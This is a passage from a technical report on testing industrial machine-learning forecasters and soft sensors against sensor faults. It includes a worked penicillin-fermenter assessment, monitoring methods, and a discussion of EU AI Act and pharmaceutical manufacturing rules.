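| Pretraining | +20% | −11% | 1.27 |

All three remedies improved the ratio, but only pretraining lowered the error under faults by more than a few percent. Pretraining reduced the average error only for offsets, drifts and frozen sensors, by 17 to 31 percent. Under the other six faults, the average error was up to 18 percent higher than without pretraining.

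The effect also varied between datasets. Pretraining lowered the average error under faults on six of the nine, three of which are racing-car recordings like those used to develop the method. For heart rate, it nearly doubled the error, from 12.5 to 23.5 beats per minute.

Unequal tuning may explain part of this failure. Brandt and colleagues tried 50 settings per dataset for adversarial training and judged them partly by performance on faults that also appear in the test. For pretraining, they adjusted only the average length of the corrupted stretches and otherwise reused the settings from the racing-car study, although the heart-rate windows have 512 time steps and the car windows have 20. They also trained each model only once, so the variation between training runs is unknown.

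No remedy worked across all the datasets, architectures and faults in these studies. Ensembles came closest for forecasters, but the soft-sensor benchmark did not include them. Changing the type of model can help more than a remedy. Without any remedy, XGBoost and CatBoost, a similar decision-tree model, had average errors under faults that were 9 and 12 percent lower, respectively, than the pretrained network's. But on every dataset, at least one fault made each model no better than always predicting the average. When XGBoost estimated tire temperature, this happened at the lowest severity tested, 0.05.

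## From test results to a decision to deploy

Most test results come from injected sensor faults. Before relying on a model, an engineer has to judge how closely those faults match the ones that will occur in the plant, which faults the tests left out, and how the plant should operate when the model fails.

### Simulated and recorded faults

In SensorFault-Bench, Windmann and colleagues concede that a low degradation ratio is evidence of robustness only under the faults they tested. They may have missed faults that are specific to one sensor technology, and they don't estimate how often any fault occurs. They conclude that their scores cannot certify safety or set operating limits. A plant would have to validate the results on its own recorded faults, for example by checking whether models rank the same under simulated and recorded faults. The other benchmarks of forecasters and soft sensors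 described above also use simulated faults, so they can't show whether the results hold for a plant's recorded faults either.

The models' ranking can easily change when the simulated fault differs from the real one. One of the invented models from earlier averages the last 100 readings, and another subtracts the second-to-last reading from the last. A loose contact adds an error of 1 to about half of the readings at random, but the tester simulates it as a constant offset of 1.

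| Fault | Mean squared change in the average | Mean squared change in the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated: constant offset | 1 | 0 |
| Real: offset that comes and goes | 0.25 | 0.5 |

The simulation makes the difference look more robust, but the real fault disturbs it twice as much as the average.

A good comparison of recorded and simulated faults needs readings from a healthy sensor beside the faulty one. The engineer runs each model on the healthy readings, on the faulty readings, and on the healthy readings with a simulated fault of the same size added. If the recorded fault raises the error much more than the simulated one, the formula for the simulated fault leaves out something important. Without the healthy sensor, the engineer can only compare errors before and during the fault, and a change in the process could explain the difference.

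Recorded faults are also a biased sample, because somebody had to notice them. Maintenance logs probably contain too many dead sensors and too few that froze for an hour at a plausible value. Records of drift are less biased if technicians measure it at every calibration.

### Combined faults

Windmann and colleagues inject one fault at a time to isolate its effect, and leave combinations to later work. If each of seven channels is independently faulty 2 percent of the time, at least one is faulty 13 percent of the time and two or more are faulty 0.8 percent of the time, so only about 6 percent of the time with any fault involves more than one. Simultaneous faults can be much more common if channels share a power supply or cable.

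In a linear model, the effects of two faults add up. If each moves the estimate by 1.2 units in the same direction, either one alone adds 1.44 to the squared error of an otherwise exact estimate, and the two together add 5.76. With eight kinds of fault and seven channels, there are 56 single faults and 1,540 pairs. If the model is too slow to run on all of them, it makes sense to start with the pairs that share a cause or push the estimate the same way.

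### Faults in the target sensor

SensorFault-Bench scores forecasts against the true future of the process and excludes persistent faults in the target's own sensor. In a live plant, the engineer sees only that sensor's readings. If the sensor freezes, a forecaster that repeats the last reading appears to have no error, and one that correctly predicts a change appears to be wrong.

A soft sensor's target values usually come from laboratory measurements, which can also be wrong. Some plants use each laboratory result to correct the soft sensor. If a result is 1 g/L too high and the software adds the whole difference between the result and the estimate, every estimate is 1 g/L too high until the next result, which is 12 hours later in the penicillin simulator. Adding only 30 percent of the difference reduces this error to 0.3 g/L but also corrects the soft sensor's own errors more slowly.

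### Predictions that steer the process

Feedback can make a fault worse than a stress test suggests. Suppose a controller adjusts a process until the soft sensor's estimate equals a set point, and half of the estimate's response comes from a channel that froze when the true value was 10. The estimate is then 5 plus half the true value. An operator raises the set point to 12. In a stress test on a recorded window with a true value of 12, the estimate is 11, an error of 1. But in operation, the controller raises the true value to 14 to bring the estimate to 12. The process ends up 2 units above its target, while the display shows it on target.

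If the estimate depended entirely on the frozen channel, it would never reach 12, and the controller would keep driving the process until it hit a physical limit. No test on recorded windows can reveal this failure, because recorded data don't change in response to the estimate. The engineer needs a simulator that includes both the process and its controller.

### A worked assessment

All numbers in this example are illustrative. A soft sensor estimates the penicillin concentration in a fermenter from dissolved oxygen, temperature and the carbon dioxide in the waste gas. Operators use the estimate to decide when to harvest. No controller uses the estimate or these three sensors, so a fault in any of them doesn't change the true concentration.

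The operating domain covers one strain of mould on the standard feed, from 20 to 220 hours after a batch starts, at 24 to 26 °C. The software shows no estimate outside this domain.

An error of up to 2 g/L would not change the harvest decision, so the tolerance band is ±2 g/L. On clean windows, the errors follow a normal distribution around zero with a standard deviation of 0.8 g/L, which puts 98.8 percent of estimates inside the band. The plant requires at least 90 percent during a fault. If a fault shifts every estimate by d, the share inside is almost exactly

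Φ((2 − d)/0.8),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. It falls to 90 percent at d = 0.97 g/L. A fault can therefore use up only about half of the band, because the model's ordinary errors need the rest.

The fault list comes from maintenance logs. A severity of 1 is the largest fault recorded in this plant, so severity doesn't need to be converted from standard deviations.

| Fault | Largest on record | Frequency | Shift in the estimate |
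|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide analyser drifts | 0.6 percentage points | 0.1 points a month, calibrated every six months | 2.5 g/L per point |
| Thermometer has an offset | 1.5 °C | once a year | 0.4 g/L per °C |
| Oxygen probe freezes | 10 hours | four times a year | 0.3 g/L per hour |
| Data link fails and software repeats the last readings | 8 hours | six times a year | 0.2 g/L per hour |

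The engineer injects each fault at increasing severity and records the severity at which the share inside the band first drops below 90 percent. The hours in the next table assume that the plant runs all year and that every freeze and link failure lasts as long as the longest on record.

| Fault | Shift at severity 1 | Severity at which the requirement fails | Hours a year below 90% | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
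| Analyser drift | 1.5 g/L | 0.65 (0.39 points) | 3,070 | Repair: calibrate more often |
| Thermometer offset | 0.6 g/L | does not fail | 0 | Alarm if it differs from a second thermometer by over 1.5 °C |
| Frozen oxygen probe | 3.0 g/L | 0.32 (3.2 hours) | 27 | Fallback: switch to a model without oxygen |
| Link failure | 1.6 g/L | 0.61 (4.9 hours) | 19 | Refusal: hide the estimate after 4 hours and request a laboratory sample |

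The frozen probe causes the largest shift, but analyser drift accounts for almost all the time that the estimates fall below the requirement. Calibrating every three months would halve the largest drift and reduce the shift it causes to 0.75 g/L, which passes. The thermometer offset also passes on its own, but the two errors together can shift the estimate by 1.35 g/L, which leaves only 79 percent of estimates inside the band.

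If technicians also check the thermometer at each visit and keep its offset below 0.5 °C, the combined shift is at most 0.95 g/L and the expected share is 90.5 percent. That is too close to the limit, because a measured share near 90 percent has a standard error of 1.3 percentage points even with 500 independent labelled windows, and samples from the same batch are not independent. Calibrating both instruments every two months is safer because it reduces the combined shift to 0.7 g/L and raises the expected share to 95 percent.

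The fallback model needs its own test. Suppose its clean errors have a standard deviation of 1.1 g/L. Some estimates then miss the band even on the side away from the shift, and a shift of only 0.52 g/L reduces the share inside the band to 90 percent. If the fallback responds to the other two sensors as the main model does, the drift just before a calibration shifts its estimate by 0.5 g/L, just within that limit. Adding a thermometer offset of 0.5 °C reduces the share to 87 percent. Even if the thermometer always had that offset, a frozen oxygen probe would coincide with a share below 90 percent for only about 15 hours a year on average. A plant might reasonably accept that, provided the software detects frozen readings within the first three hours.

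With these changes, the plant could use the soft sensor to help decide when to harvest. The assessment assumes that faults leave the process unchanged, so it would not justify letting the sensor's estimate control the feed.

### The Industrial AI Robustness Card

Windmann and colleagues designed the Industrial AI Robustness Card to record this kind of evidence in a standard form. It has five parts: general information, intended use, data, evaluation and limitations. Each part lists the articles of the EU AI Act that it helps to document.

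The data part defines the operating domain. Engineers can set a range for each sensor by hand or estimate where the training data become sparse. Ranges are easier to explain, but they include combinations that never occurred in training, such as the highest temperature together with the lowest oxygen level.

The card's protocol recommends test scenarios taken from real batches, machines or operating conditions. Engineers add simulated faults where real near-failures are scarce. For each scenario, they report several error measures and the coverage and width of the prediction intervals. For simulated faults, they also report a curve of error against severity or a combined score. They fix the random seeds and record the data and software versions so that others can repeat the test.

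The published example covers an LSTM that takes 90 time steps from the penicillin simulator and returns 30. If readings are 12 minutes apart, that is 18 hours of input and 6 hours of output. Its scenarios include sensor noise, missing channels and injected faults, but not long periods of fouling, rare mechanical faults or disturbances in the feed supply. The card restricts the model to research and excludes production use and direct control of equipment. Windmann and colleagues report that most of the work went into structuring the data and scenarios, after which software could generate the card.

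The card describes a model rather than the whole system, so it leaves out hardware, user documentation and most of the risk management. It also has little information on security, explanations of individual predictions, or how operators work with the model. Windmann and colleagues state that the card alone is not enough for a high-risk system.

Two omissions are more serious for a decision to deploy. The protocol has no step for estimating how often each fault occurs, and it does not require a specific action for each failure. Without fault frequencies, the frozen oxygen probe in the worked example would look like the main problem. An engineer who uses the card should add both the frequency estimates and the actions.

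### Monitoring after launch

Monitoring extends the stress test to faults that occur in use. Input checks come first because they don't require the true value of the predicted quantity. The card's protocol suggests the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test for comparing test scenarios with the training data, and the same test can compare live readings with the training data. For each value, the test compares the share of readings below it in the two samples, then takes the largest difference. For a normally distributed channel, an offset of half a standard deviation produces a difference of 0.20. With a 5 percent false-alarm rate, the threshold is about 1.36/√n for n independent readings, so it falls to that level at about 48 readings.

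The fermenter produces 48 readings in less than 10 hours, but successive readings are so similar that treating them as independent would cause many false alarms. The comparison must also use training data from the same stage of the batch, since a fermenter on its second day differs from one on its eighth. Testing each channel separately cannot detect a delay between channels, because the delay leaves each channel's values unchanged.

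Prediction intervals provide a later check. If 90 percent intervals are accurate, about 2 of every 20 laboratory results should fall outside them. Suppose the plant takes a sample every 12 hours and raises an alarm when 5 or more results in a block of 20 fall outside their intervals. If the intervals are accurate and misses are independent, 4 percent of blocks will trigger a false alarm, or about one every eight months. If a fault cuts coverage to 60 percent, 95 percent of blocks will trigger the alarm. However, each block takes 10 days to collect. Sudden widening of the intervals is visible immediately, but only some methods widen them when the inputs look unusual.

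An alarm doesn't show whether a sensor failed or the process changed, so somebody has to inspect the sensor. When the inspection confirms a fault, plant staff can compare the recorded sensor data with the simulated faults.

### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act places its strictest technical duties on AI systems it classifies as high-risk. *Article 15* requires these systems to reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to perform consistently throughout their life. They must also be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings, which would include sensor faults. Suppliers may achieve this with redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans, so the fallback model in the worked example is the kind of measure the article describes.

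Article 15 of the EU AI Act doesn't specify a degradation ratio, a tolerance band or a list of faults to test. Instead, the Commission must encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. A separate paragraph of the article covers deliberate attacks, including adversarial examples, so a stress test with sensor faults addresses only part of the article. The rule on feedback loops applies to systems that keep learning after deployment. It doesn't cover a soft sensor that controls a plant with a fixed model, but the general duty of resilience still applies if the system is high-risk.

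*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions. In practice, resilience and accuracy can also conflict. All three remedies that Brandt and colleagues tried on soft sensors improved the degradation ratio but raised the clean error. The phrase "as resilient as possible" does not specify how much accuracy a supplier should give up.

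None of these high-risk duties applies yet in December 2026. An amendment of July 2026, published on EUR-Lex, moved their start from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III. For systems covered by the product laws in Annex I, it set the start at 2 August 2028. The amendment cites late technical standards as one reason for the delay. It also moves AI in machinery to the machinery regulation, to which the Commission must add corresponding requirements by August 2028.

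Systems already on the market are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A supplier that has lawfully sold one unit before the deadline can keep selling the same design. A soft sensor's exemption may therefore depend on when retraining counts as a significant change. The Commission must publish guidance on monitoring plans for high-risk systems by 2 September 2027.

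### Are pharmaceutical soft sensors high-risk?

In the card's penicillin example, Windmann and colleagues write that soft sensors which inform manufacturing decisions, batch release or dosing will "very likely" count as high-risk under Article 6 and Annex III. The Act's text does not support this for an ordinary soft sensor in a medicines factory.

*High-risk AI systems*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, lists the eight areas in Annex III: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and justice. Making medicines is not among them. According to the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, the critical infrastructure entry covers safety components in digital infrastructure, road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. A soft sensor in a waterworks could therefore be high-risk if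 it served a safety function, but a fermenter is not infrastructure of this kind.

The other route to high-risk status is through regulated products. The European Commission's *High-risk AI in regulated products* explains that the system must be a product covered by one of the laws in Annex I, or a safety component of one, and that the product must also need an outside body's assessment before sale. The Future of Life Institute's *Annex I* reproduces the list of laws, which covers medical devices and diagnostic tests but not medicines. A model that sets the dose in an insulin pump could well be high-risk, but one that estimates the penicillin concentration in a tank probably is not.

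The card dates from 2025, and the 2026 amendment further weakens its claim. Under the new wording in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), systems used only for optimization, automation or quality control unrelated to safety are not safety components. Systems whose failure would endanger health still are. A supplier might argue that a bad batch endangers patients, but the soft sensor would still need to be part of a regulated product or critical infrastructure.

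### Technical standards and aviation guidance

The ISO/IEC 24029 series on the robustness of neural networks has an overview of assessment methods in part 1, a technical report from 2021, and describes how to use formal methods, such as the proofs described earlier, in part 2, from 2023. Windmann and colleagues find the overview too general to serve as a test protocol and consider formal guarantees hard to apply to typical industrial models. The published proofs partly support their view of formal guarantees, since they cover small errors in each reading but not frozen channels or delays. A plant could sensibly use proofs for calibration errors and stress tests for other faults.

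The aviation regulator EASA gives more detailed guidance in a 2024 concept paper on machine learning that assists people or works in a team with them. EASA and Collins Aerospace report from a joint project that formal methods can help meet the paper's objectives on stability, robustness and intended behavior. Binding duties for aircraft will come through aviation law. The 2026 amendment requires the Commission to take the AI Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes certain aviation rules for AI safety components.

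### Manufacturing rules for medicines

A penicillin plant that falls outside the high-risk category must still follow the EU's rules on good manufacturing practice. The Commission proposed Annex 22, on artificial intelligence, and consulted on it in 2025. In November 2026, Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI* still described it as a draft.

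According to Scilife, a software vendor, the draft requires independent test data, separate results for subgroups, confidence thresholds and checks for input drift. In the worked assessment, the subgroups could be stages of a batch, and the system could withhold estimates that fall below a confidence threshold. Until the annex takes effect, companies must follow the existing Annex 11 on computerised systems, which is not specific to AI.

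The draft also advised against dynamic, adaptive and probabilistic models in critical applications. GMP Publishing's *Annex 22* reports that the European Medicines Agency is reassessing this position and scheduled a workshop on the annex for 30 June and 1 July 2026. The outcome matters for soft sensors that keep learning from laboratory results, and it could also affect randomized smoothing, which can return slightly different estimates for the same window unless the software reuses the same random numbers.
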